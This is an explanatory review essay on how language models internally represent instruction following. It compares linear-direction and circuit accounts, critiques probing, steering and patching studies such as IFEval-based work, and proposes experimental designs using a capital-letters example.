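# Whether language models follow instructions through a linear direction, a distributed circuit or both, and how this varies across model families

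## What instructions, directions and circuits are

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a prompt asks, including meeting any requirements about length, language or format. A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a base model, and then train it further to answer requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Chatbots use instruction-tuned models.

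Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, have looked for how an instruction in the prompt affects the reply. Some report a direction, meaning one quantity in the model's internal state that tracks or produces instruction-following. Others report a circuit, meaning many parts that each contribute to it. Whether these findings conflict depends on how the two terms are defined, and the literature uses them loosely.

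### From the prompt to the reply

One example of a prompt with an instruction is "List some facts about Lionel Messi, in capital letters". *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses the same request for facts but asks for JSON (a data format) instead of capital letters.

The model's software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "MESSI" usually splits into different tokens from "Messi", so the instruction to reply in capitals affects nearly every token of the reply. The software then adds a few marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) calls these markers connectors. They contain no words from the request, but the model predicts the first token of its reply from the last connector, so whatever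 puts that first token in capitals must be available there.

For every token the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 896 in the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, two of the models Rocchetti and Ferrara examined. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 and 24 in those two models), and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. In slightly simplified notation from *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a layer takes the state z and computes z′ = z + Attn(Norm(z)), then z″ = z′ + MLP(Norm(z′)). Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. Attn is the sum of several attention heads, each of which brings over information from earlier tokens, so a head at a connector can bring over information from the words "capital letters". The MLP works on one token at a time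 and consists of many neurons, each of which computes a number and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. After the last layer, the model uses the final state to score every token in its vocabulary, chooses one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Because each head and neuron adds its output to the stream, a researcher can work out what any one of them contributed. Researchers say that a component "reads" the stream when it takes input from it and "writes" when it adds its output. Attention reaches only backwards, so the state at "Messi" cannot contain anything about capitals, which the prompt has not yet mentioned. Every token of the reply, however, can look back at "capital letters" directly. The model therefore doesn't strictly need to store the demand for capitals anywhere, because it could look it up again for each word.

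### Two senses of "instruction"

In the broad sense, any request is an instruction, including "List some facts about Lionel Messi". Stolfo and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a self-contained constraint, such as "in capital letters", that a user can attach to many different requests. They do this to separate following instructions from having knowledge, since a model can answer in capitals even if it has no information about football.

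Other work studies whole tasks. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on the same adjective under two instructions, "state its antonym" and "state its comparative form". The instruction determines which word is right, and the task ends once the model produces it. By contrast, an instruction to write in capitals doesn't change the facts about Messi, and the model has to follow it for a hundred words or more. A mechanism that does one of these jobs may not do the other. Papers on tasks and papers on constraints still cite each other as related work. Rocchetti and Ferrara reject the division altogether, calling the split between request and constraint artificial and scoring the whole prompt as one task. Results from the two lines of work may well agree, but that still needs evidence.

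The usual benchmark for constraints is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction, all of which a simple program can check. One is "Your entire response should be in English, capital letters only." Others ask for a minimum number of words, a given keyword, valid JSON or no commas. Strict scoring checks the reply as it stands. Loose scoring checks eight versions of it, with markdown asterisks, the first line and the last line removed in every combination, and accepts the reply if any version passes. A list of facts in capitals whose first line is "Sure, here it is:" fails under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring. Loose scoring can also accept a reply that breaks a word limit, if removing a line brings it within the limit. Scores also depend on whether they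 count single instructions or whole prompts. In November 2023, under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the single instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts.

IFEval's program checks only the constraint, so "MESSI MESSI MESSI" would count as a success. Later benchmarks are harder. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, which use more varied constraints and combine more of them. IFEval still matters here because much of the work on internal directions relies on it.

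### Directions

A direction is a vector of length one in the residual stream, and the projection of a state on it is a number that measures how far the state extends in that direction. As an invented example, suppose the stream held two numbers instead of thousands. At the last token before the reply, plain requests have an average state of (2, 2), and the same requests with "in capital letters" added have an average of (5, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a new prompt produces the state (4, 3), its projection is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Plain requests average 2.8 on this scale and requests for capitals average 7.8, so the new prompt is closer to the plain ones.

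Changing the state uses the same arithmetic. Adding 3 units along the direction moves the state to (5.8, 5.4), where the projection is 7.8, the average for prompts that ask for capitals. Subtracting 4.8 units instead moves it to (1.12, −0.84), where the projection is zero and the part at right angles to the direction is unchanged.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store many properties as directions. An early sign came from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which says that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, which says that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes more than one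 direction to represent. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of data.

Of the four, the feature is the easiest to get wrong. The survey describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that weight and add the numbers in a state, distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers trained the probes to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Instructions could pose a similar problem, because whether the model obeyed and whether the prompt included a request for capitals are different features, and a model might encode one clearly and the other hardly at all. The survey's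 table of evidence covers features from gender and sentiment to refusal but no formatting constraints, so the hypothesis's record on other features is weak evidence about capitals.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) caution, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that a displacement and a probe's weights are different kinds of mathematical object. The difference (3, 4) is a displacement, a step from one state to another, while a probe's weights are a rule for reading states. If the invented states are rewritten in coordinates that make the first number ten times as large, the displacement becomes (30, 4), but a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) has to change to (0.06, 0.8) to give the same readings. The two vectors pointed the same way before the change and are now about 78 degrees apart. So a successful probe does not by itself supply a vector that will change behaviour, even though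 both are lists of the same length and papers often call both "the direction".

### Circuits and the word "distributed"

A circuit is a set of attention heads and neurons, and the connections between them, that jointly produce a behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by representing the model's computation as a graph and searching for a small connected part that accounts for the output. For example, a hypothetical circuit for replying in capital letters might contain an early head that joins "capital" to "letters", a middle head that copies the result to the last connector, and late neurons that raise the scores of upper-case tokens. Removing any of these would spoil the reply, even though the middle head only passes on a result. Sun and colleagues start from the warning that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies a signal that other components made.

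"Distributed" is a vaguer word. It can mean that a computation is spread over layers, over components within a layer, or over token positions. A computation can be distributed in one of these senses and localised in another, so the same experiment could be cited for either side. For example, Bigoulaeva and colleagues ask whether a model forms a summary of an instruction before it reads the query or works the instruction out piecemeal afterwards. They find a usable summary at the last token of the instruction, which makes their result localised in token position. But the result is distributed over layers, because copying the states of two layers into another run together had a larger effect than the sum of copying each alone.

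That experiment also depends on word order. Bigoulaeva and colleagues put the instruction before the query, so the state at the instruction's last token cannot depend on the query. In the Messi prompt, the constraint comes at the end, so the state at "letters" can already contain information about Messi. Repeating the measurement would require putting the constraint first, as in "In capital letters, list some facts about Lionel Messi".

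*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) reports that Llama models shift from reading the prompt to carrying out the operation at a consistent depth. This finding doesn't establish whether one component or many produce the shift.

### Readable, sufficient, necessary

Evidence for any of these structures varies in strength. A property is readable from a state if a probe can recover it. Lee and colleagues call this a claim about the formation of a representation and distinguish it from a claim about use, that later layers rely on the representation to produce the output. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell different tasks' instructions apart with more than 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models, but they conclude that only instruction tuning lets those states determine which processing follows.

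Showing that a model uses a structure requires an intervention. A structure is sufficient if adding it restores the behaviour. Two common tests for this are steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text, and activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run, say one whose prompt asks for capitals, into another whose prompt does not. A structure is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. A structure can have one property without the other. If two heads can each carry the instruction to write in capitals alone, each is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still works when one is removed. If the model needs both heads, each is necessary, but patching in only one will not restore the behaviour.

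Removal experiments also differ in what they measure. Rocchetti and Ferrara erase the information that a probe for one task relies on, then measure how far the accuracy of another task's probe falls. This method, which they call causal ablation, shows whether two tasks share information that probes can read. Testing whether the model would still follow the instruction requires erasing the information inside the model as it runs and checking the text it writes.

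### Four accounts

On the simplest account, a model has one general compliance direction, and a high projection onto it means the model is following its instruction, whatever that instruction is. *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea as an "instruction-following dimension", although the paper's direction generalized only to new tasks, not to new kinds of instruction. Even if this account succeeded completely, a single number could indicate whether the model will comply but could hardly specify what the instruction asks for, so some other structure would have to represent that content.

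Another account is that each instruction has its own direction, such as one for capitals and another for JSON. Stolfo and colleagues compute vectors of this kind. Their study is not evidence for one shared dimension, though other papers sometimes cite it as such alongside that of Heo and colleagues. Models need not run out of room for so many directions, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to recover each of them.

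Each instruction may instead have its own circuit, with little overlap between the parts that produce capital letters and the parts that produce JSON. Rocchetti and Ferrara come closest to this view. They argue that models coordinate separate skills rather than use a universal mechanism, but they rely mainly on probes and do not map the circuits.

In the remaining account, many components together write a compact intermediate state, which many later components read and use. This state looks like a direction or a small set of directions. Sun and colleagues describe this arrangement for instruction following. Each account, in its pure form, leads to predictions that the others do not.

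| Account | Linear probe | Steering | Patching | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general compliance direction | One probe predicts obedience, even for kinds of instruction absent from its training | One vector raises obedience to any instruction in the prompt, but yields no capitals unless the prompt asks for them | Copying the projection from an obedient run repairs a disobedient one, whatever the instruction | Obedience to every instruction falls |
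| One direction per instruction | Each probe works for its own instruction and fails for others | The capitals vector yields capitals even unasked, and does nothing for JSON | Copying the projection on the capitals direction transfers capitals only | Capitals disappear and JSON survives |
| A separate circuit per instruction | No firm prediction: a probe may succeed wherever the circuit leaves a readable trace | A single vector has weak or erratic effects | One set of heads and neurons restores capitals, another set restores JSON | Removing the set for capitals spares JSON |
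| A compact state that many components write and read | A probe identifies the instruction at certain layers and token positions | A vector works at those places and poorly elsewhere | Copying the state transfers the instruction; single components restore a fraction | Erasing the state stops the behaviour; removing one writer does little |

Real models may combine directions and circuits, and some cells in the table are weaker evidence than they look. For instance, a vector could activate a circuit through a single trigger, so successful steering would not rule out a circuit.

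The general direction and the compact state are the hardest pair to tell apart. Suppose that, on prompts asking for capitals, a probe at a middle layer separates runs where the model follows the instruction from runs where it does not, and adding a vector at the same layer makes more replies come out in capitals. Both accounts predict these results. The vector could have raised the model's general compliance, as the first account holds, or supplied the state that a few dozen heads and neurons would otherwise have written, as the second holds. Averaging over many instructions does not help much, because the states for different instructions may share a common part, which the average will pick out whether or not any later component uses it.

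A researcher can use a second instruction to test whether a model's internal state carries the content of an instruction or only a general tendency to comply. She copies the state from a run that asks for capitals into a run that asks for JSON. If the state carries the instruction's content, the reply should shift towards capitals. If she copies only the state's projection onto a general compliance direction, the model should keep producing JSON, perhaps more reliably. She can also look upstream for the components that produce the state, which the general-direction account doesn't cover.

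"Both" can be a good answer if it specifies which part is the direction and which is the circuit. Sun and colleagues propose a testable version: components in shallow layers carry features of the instruction, heads in the middle layers gather these features into an instruction direction, and later modules specific to the instruction turn that direction into text. Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose another version for whole tasks, in which similar early heads build a state that selects different later heads for different tasks. An experimenter could refute either proposal, for example by erasing the direction or state and finding that the later components work as before. The bare statement that instruction following is "both linear and distributed" is too vague to refute, because every neuron in a transformer writes along a fixed direction, so any circuit that includes neurons would satisfy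 it.

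## Choosing the instructions, the comparison prompts and the measure of success

Probing, steering and patching all start by comparing two conditions, such as prompts that ask for capital letters and prompts that don't. What the conditions share cancels out, but any difference between them can affect the result, including differences the researcher didn't intend. The choice of conditions therefore partly determines the answer.

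Suppose that every instruction adds a vector g to the model's state, that a request for capitals also adds c, and that a request for JSON adds j instead of c. Subtracting the state for a plain request from the state for the same request with an instruction to use capitals gives g + c. Subtracting the JSON state from the capitals state gives c − j, so a researcher who ran only this comparison would not find the general component g. Running only the plain comparison would give a vector that includes g, but the researcher couldn't tell how much of the vector g makes up.

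### Five comparisons

The simplest comparison is between a request and the same request with an instruction added, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without "in capital letters". Stolfo and colleagues build their vectors this way and average over many requests, which removes most of what is specific to any one request. But averaging can't remove anything that always accompanies the instruction, such as the extra prompt length and the associations of the instruction's own words. For example, their vector for replying in Urdu most strongly promotes tokens such as "Islam" and "Pakistan", which relate to a topic rather than to the language itself. It can help to add a control prompt that mentions capitals without asking for them, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi, who signs his name in capital letters".

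Comparing obeyed with disobeyed instructions comes closer to isolating compliance. For example, every prompt asks for capitals, and the researcher sorts the prompts by whether the reply complied. Heo and colleagues make this kind of comparison, pairing each kind of instruction with the same 100 tasks so that differences between tasks aren't mistaken for differences between instructions. The prompts that fail may still differ from the ones that succeed, because some requests are harder to answer under the constraint or invite longer replies, which give the model more chances to break it. No design removes this problem entirely for states that precede the reply, because the model computes the same state before its first word each time it gets the same prompt, even if random sampling then produces capitals in one reply and not in another. Any difference in that state between obedient and disobedient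 runs is therefore a difference between prompts. The comparison also requires some failures. Phi-3 followed one of the five kinds of instruction every time, so Heo and colleagues couldn't make the comparison for that kind.

A researcher can instead keep the request fixed and change the instruction. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* uses a prompt that lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the value of one field. Changing the requested field from "glyph" to "fruit" changes the right answer from "sigma" to "orange", while the rest of the prompt and its length in tokens stay the same. The antonym and comparative prompts of Bigoulaeva and colleagues use the same design. It removes differences in length and difficulty fairly well, but it also removes g. It also makes patching results ambiguous, because if a patch makes the model reply "orange", the copied state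 may have held the instruction or, at a late layer, the finished answer. The paper's control, which copies states at tokens in the list of facts, could not have changed the reply. In its example prompts the facts come before the instruction, so the states there can't depend on it, and each copied state is identical to the one it replaces.

Rocchetti and Ferrara supply finished replies instead of having the model write them. Half of the replies are correct, and they come from four models and existing collections of text. When the instruction is to write a sentence of four words, "The sky is blue" is correct and "I love music" is not. This method provides plenty of failures, even for instructions that the model would always follow. It tests whether the model's state reflects that a text fits the instruction, not whether the model would have written that text. A probe may also detect other properties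 of the reply. In their illustrative example, the correct JSON object has braces and its incorrect counterpart has none, so a probe could do well by detecting braces. One remedy is to use every reply twice, under one instruction that it satisfies and another that it violates. For example, "MESSI WAS BORN IN ROSARIO" is correct under "in capital letters" and incorrect under "in small letters". Supplied replies cannot show whether the model plans ahead before the reply begins. If the same prompt precedes both a correct and an incorrect reply, the states up to that point are identical, so a probe there must perform at chance whether or not the model plans ahead.

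The remaining comparison keeps the prompt the same and changes the model. Sun and colleagues compare an instruction-tuned model with its base model, which isolates the effects of the extra training. Besides instruction following, that training also changes tone, typical reply length and refusals. The tuned model has also learned what the marker tokens around a user's turn mean, and the base model may not have. Removing the markers only for the base model doesn't solve this, because the two models then receive different prompts. Rocchetti and Ferrara's baseline has a similar flaw, because it is open-ended text without markers ("What a beautiful"), while their instructed prompts include them.

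### Disobedience or inability

A model that misses a target of exactly eight words may have ignored the instruction, or it may be bad at counting. A probe trained on both kinds of failure could be detecting how difficult the task is instead of whether the model is following the instruction. The researcher therefore needs evidence that the model is capable of the task before treating a failure as a case of ignoring the instruction.

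Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, put the same question to a model under a standard and a non-standard instruction. The non-standard instruction asks for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They score everything against the ordinary right answer, so a right answer under the non-standard instruction reveals that the model carried on as usual. Their failure rate covers only the questions that the model answered correctly under the standard instruction:

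failure rate = (questions given the ordinary answer under both instructions) ÷ (questions answered correctly under the standard instruction)

One study tested five Qwen3.5 models and averaged the results over three prompt wordings. On reading-comprehension questions, the model with 0.8 billion parameters chose the right option 70% of the time when asked for it. When asked for a wrong option instead, it still chose the right one on 96% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. That rate was 25% for the model with 9 billion parameters and 4% for the one with 27 billion.

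Restricting the count to questions the model can answer makes a large difference. When asked to double its answers on one set of arithmetic problems, the smallest model gave the ordinary answer only 15% of the time overall, but about 61% of the time on the problems it could solve. It could solve only 9% of them, so the low overall rate is weak evidence of obedience. The 61% is also a rough figure, because it is based on about 16 problems. The measure doesn't check that the other answers were doubled, so a model that answers 17 when the doubled answer is 16 hasn't complied but isn't counted as failing. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that picked letters at random would appear to obey a request for a wrong answer three times out of four.

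For whole tasks, a judge can read the model's answers and separate failures to follow the instruction from wrong answers that still follow it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues had a language model rate whether an answer suited the instruction without showing it the query, so a wrong answer of the right kind could still count as following the instruction.

Another approach is to choose an instruction so easy that models rarely fail for lack of ability. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told models to answer every question with "USA", inserted between 1 and 50 earlier exchanges in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU", and then asked a new question. They tested 13 models with this and four other fixed phrases. Averaged over all the numbers of planted replies, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. General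 ability doesn't explain the spread, since the rates showed no significant correlation with either of two standard benchmarks.

The kind of reply also mattered. When the instruction called for a full response, such as a translation into Russian against a pattern of French, the average across models rose from 27% to 43%, and GPT-5.2 went from 10% to 57%. Camassa and Shiller suspected that models follow an instruction more reliably when their output varies, and follow-up tests on three models support this. Instructions to sort questions into "science" or "humanities" with a single word were about as fragile as instructions to repeat a fixed phrase, while instructions to write a few sentences of unrelated facts held up at least as well as translation. A study of internal mechanisms that uses only one-word answers may therefore be testing models under the conditions in which they most readily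 copy the pattern.

This design is useful for studying mechanisms because it lets researchers produce failures without changing the instruction. But it does change the context, so a fair control has the same number of planted replies, all of them compliant. Some failures may also not be disobedience. When Hermes-4 70B was run with reasoning switched on, one reasoning trace ended with the conclusion that the user must have meant French all along. Another settled on "USA" for every answer, but the reply was "EU". The first looks like a reinterpretation of the instruction and the second like a failure to carry it out, and I would not expect one internal signal to mark both.

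### When the wording changes the score

The three wordings that Farajidizaji and Raina averaged over gave different results. For the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news, the failure rate was 57% with a standard deviation of 47 points across wordings, so whether the model complied depended largely on how the request was phrased.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models 100 short tasks with an exact word count and changed only the sentence that stated the count. Across eleven models, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right count 49.5% of the time. The logically equivalent "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points (95% interval 12.9 to 29.0).

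The rest of the results don't fit the explanation that models handle negative wording badly. "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" lowered compliance by only 2.6 points, which could be chance. In a separate comparison on nine models, an entirely positive sentence that put the number at the end lowered compliance by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the worst "avoid" form in that comparison. When the researchers asked for strict JSON instead of a word count, the "avoid" wording did best. Ambiguous wording isn't a good explanation either. Five human annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" demands exactly N words, yet models complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the plain form.

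This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a compliance direction. If a model matched the averages above and a data set had equal numbers of "exactly" and "avoid" prompts, about 63% of the obeyed prompts would use "exactly", against 42% of the disobeyed ones. A probe that detected only the wording would reach an AUROC of about 0.61. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.) This would look like a weak compliance signal, and it would carry over to new tasks because the same wordings would appear there. The concern has some empirical support, since Heo and colleagues found that their direction aligned more closely with changes in phrasing than with changes in difficulty.

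The researcher should therefore keep some paraphrases away from the probe or vector until the final test. This isn't quite enough, because a new paraphrase can share whatever property made an old one hard, such as a number at the end. She should also compare obeyed with disobeyed prompts separately within each wording, so that differences in phrasing can't help the probe.

### A design for capital letters

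The Messi example needs several versions of each request, and each version deals with a different rival explanation.

| Prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| List some facts about Lionel Messi | Shows how often capitals appear unasked |
| List some facts about Lionel Messi, in capital letters | Carries the instruction under study |
| List some facts about Lionel Messi, in small letters | Keeps the form of the instruction and changes its content |
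| List some facts about Lionel Messi, who signs his name in capital letters | Mentions capitals without asking for them |
| Copy this sentence in capital letters: Messi was born in Rosario | Checks that the model can produce capitals |

With 200 such requests, a researcher might use 120 to compute the direction, 40 to choose the layer and steering strength, and 40 for the final test. She would split eight paraphrases of the instruction across the same three stages, four, two and two. The paraphrases should include at least one negative form ("Do not use any lower-case letters") and some that put the instruction before the request. Zhan and colleagues did not test capitalisation, so she would first measure how often the model obeys each wording without intervention. In the final test, she would try the new requests with both the familiar and the held-out wordings. If the result is much worse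 with the held-out wordings, the direction depends on phrasing.

Many current models will follow this instruction nearly every time. To get failures, she can add earlier replies in ordinary lower case to the prompt, as Camassa and Shiller did with "EU", and increase their number until the model complies about half the time. She would then compare only prompts with the same number of added replies.

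A program can score each reply by recording whether all of it is in capitals and what share of its letters are. The share distinguishes a reply that lapses in its last line from one that never uses capitals. Replies to the same prompts without the instruction should be scored too, as a baseline. Stolfo and colleagues found that about 10% of replies met a format constraint by accident, for instance by containing no commas, though replies should seldom be all in capitals by accident. Because a page of "MESSI" would pass this test, a separate judge who sees the request but not the constraint should rate whether the reply answers the request.

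If she steers the model, she also needs to know what steering in a random direction would do. *Who is In Charge?*, a study of conflicts between instructions from different roles, reports that random directions also raised compliance, but in Heo and colleagues' four models they lowered it. So she can't assume that the effect is zero or predict its sign. She can draw 20 random vectors, scale each to the length of the capitals vector, and add each one separately at the same layer and token positions. If the capitals vector were no better than a random one, it would beat all 20 only about one time in 21.

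Random vectors are a lenient control because most of them point in directions along which the model's states barely vary. A stricter control uses the same pairs of prompts, with and without the instruction, but reverses the subtraction in a randomly chosen half of the pairs before averaging. The result is then rescaled to the length of the real vector. It comes from the same requests and wordings, but what all the pairs share has largely cancelled out.

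## Testing for one general compliance direction with probes

If one direction represents compliance with any instruction, a linear probe should be able to find it. To train the probe, researchers run the model on many prompts that contain an instruction and record the residual stream state h at a fixed place, such as the last token before the reply. They label each state by whether the reply complied. The probe's score is w·h + b, where w has one weight for each number in h and b is a constant. Training adjusts w until states tend to score high when the model complied and low when it didn't. The candidate direction is w scaled to length one.

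The probe's score on its own training prompts means very little. A state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large a flat boundary can separate a few hundred points under almost any labelling, even a random one. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on. She can hold back some requests, for example by training the probe on the instruction to write in capitals with requests about Messi and volcanoes, then testing it on the same instruction with a request about tea. Or she can hold back a whole kind of instruction, for example by training the probe on JSON, word limits and forbidden commas, then testing it on capitals.

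Probes can test for a general compliance direction only if they are evaluated on a type of instruction left out of their training. A probe trained on instructions to write in capitals could predict compliance on new requests by detecting whatever makes capitals hard to keep up, such as a request for a long reply or a piece of code. That might not help at all in predicting compliance with instructions to use JSON.

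### An easier label: whether the instruction is there

The same classifier can instead be trained to detect whether a prompt contains an instruction at all. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models questions from three benchmarks, with and without one sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. A linear classifier separated the two sets using the model's internal state just before the reply, with accuracy rising to 1.0 in the deeper layers. They conclude that alignment behaviour is linearly encoded.

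The number of dimensions in the space doesn't explain this result. Randomly labelled states usually stop being separable when there are more than about twice as many states as dimensions. One of the benchmarks, a set of 8,792 school mathematics problems, gives about 17,600 states, over four times the number of dimensions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The test was still lenient, because Saglam and colleagues checked whether a boundary separates the states they fitted, not how well it sorts new ones.

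The larger problem is that the label depends only on whether the prompt contains the instruction, not on what the model writes. Every prompt in one set contains the same fifteen or so extra tokens. The last token of the prompt can attend to them, and they normally change the model's reply, so the states should separate. The same should hold for "in capital letters", and probably for the control prompt in which Messi signs his name in capitals. A model that ignored the instruction every time might produce states that separate just as cleanly.

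Saglam and colleagues also built a steering vector from the difference between cluster averages. Adding it at the final token produced step-by-step answers. They call this result preliminary causal evidence, but it supports at most a direction specific to the instruction to reason step by step.

### The "instruction-following dimension"

Heo and colleagues labelled each example by whether the model obeyed the instruction. They used 500 prompts, made from 100 tasks for each of five kinds of instruction from IFEval: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a set number of times, include placeholders, and end with a given sentence. The models were Mistral 7B, Phi-3-mini, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. To test whether the probes generalized to unseen tasks, they trained them on 70 of the 100 tasks and tested them on the other 30. For unseen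 kinds of instruction, they trained on four kinds and tested on the fifth, leaving out each in turn.

They call the most important position "first token", a misleading name for the state at the end of the prompt, before the model has produced anything. They also recorded states halfway through the reply and at its end. The table gives AUROC values at the earliest of the three layers they examined (layer 16 in the larger Llama, layer 14 in the others). An AUROC of 0.77 means that the probe scores a randomly chosen obeyed prompt higher than a randomly chosen disobeyed one 77% of the time.

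| Model | Unseen tasks, end of prompt | Unseen tasks, halfway through reply | Unseen tasks, end of reply | Unseen kinds of instruction, end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.83 means the average scores for obeyed and disobeyed prompts are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.56 means they are about 0.2 apart. Heo and colleagues repeated the test with all 25 kinds of instruction in IFEval, and 20 tasks for each, in case four kinds were too few to learn from. The probes still failed to transfer, and Heo and colleagues conclude that there is no "global" dimension.

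Some individual results differed from the averages. For "include certain keywords", probes trained on the other kinds of instruction reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 in the larger Llama and 0.63 to 0.68 in Phi-3. For "avoid certain keywords", they scored 0.41 to 0.46 in Mistral, slightly worse than guessing. With 100 prompts per kind, chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.06 in either direction, and more if successes and failures are unbalanced. The Mistral result could therefore easily be noise. The "include certain keywords" results are less likely to be, although they are the best of 19 combinations of model and instruction.

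The good results on unseen tasks may also overstate how well the probe detects compliance. Heo and colleagues describe a split across the 100 tasks, which suggests that all five kinds of instruction appeared in both the training and the test prompts. If so, a probe could score well by recognising the kind of instruction and predicting success from how often the model follows that kind. If a model followed one kind 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, with equal numbers of prompts, a probe that detected only the kind would reach an AUROC of about 0.77, the same as the score for Llama 2 7B. Phi-3, which has the highest score in the table, never failed one of its five kinds, which gives a probe a strong cue. The cue disappears when every test prompt has the same kind of instruction, so losing it could explain some of the drop between the two tests. Computing the AUROC within each kind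 and then averaging would remove the problem.

A probe may also miss a weak general direction, because it uses whatever best separates its training prompts, and training may give more weight to stronger signals for each instruction. Fitting one direction per instruction and measuring the angles between them would be more sensitive. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a consistent cosine of 0.1 between the capitals and JSON directions would be notable, even though it is far too small for one probe to work for both. Noise pulls these cosines towards zero. To measure by how much, the researcher would also need to fit the capitals direction twice, on separate halves of the prompts, and check how closely the two results agree.

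Research on related properties suggests what probes for compliance might find. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) looked for directions that predict whether a model's answer is correct and found several, often nearly at right angles to each other and each sensitive to the type of data and task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a truth probe trained on one arithmetic task reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual-recall tasks at one layer, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred weakly. Adding an instruction to assess truth changed how well the probes transferred. A study of compliance should therefore report results for every pairing of training and test instructions. Leaving out one kind of instruction at a time, as Heo and colleagues did, could miss a pair of instructions that share a direction.

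### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can detect a property that plays no part in producing the reply. Later heads and neurons read the residual stream through their own weights, so information in directions those weights leave out doesn't affect them. For example, a state might consist of two numbers, with the next layer using only the first. If the second number tracks prompt length, and the model fails more often on long prompts, a probe can predict failures from the second number even though changing it would not affect the reply.

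Heo and colleagues tried to close this gap by steering, which the next section covers in detail. They added a small multiple of the probe's weights to the state at the end of the prompt and compared the effect with that of adding a random direction.

| Model | Replies that comply, unmodified | With a random direction | With the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57% | 55% | 59% |
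| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

The probe's direction did best in every model, and GPT-4's ratings of the replies did not fall. But the gains are small, since two percentage points on 500 prompts is ten replies. In the larger Llama, the 11-point advantage over random directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the success rate under random directions had a standard deviation of 12 points across three runs. The probe was also trained on the same prompts used in the steering test, though Heo and colleagues report that holding out 30% of the data gave similar but slightly worse results. Since the training data covered all five kinds of instruction, the test can't show that the direction would help with a sixth.

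The choice of layer matters more. The intervention changed the state in the last layer, where results depended less on the size of the added vector. No later layer processes that state, so a change there at the end of the prompt can directly affect only the scores for the first token of the reply. Any effect on the rest of the reply comes from a different opening word. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the middle layers use the direction to organise the reply. In Phi-3, the signal was also weakest in the last layer, where the probe's AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.65, compared with 0.88 in the early layer.

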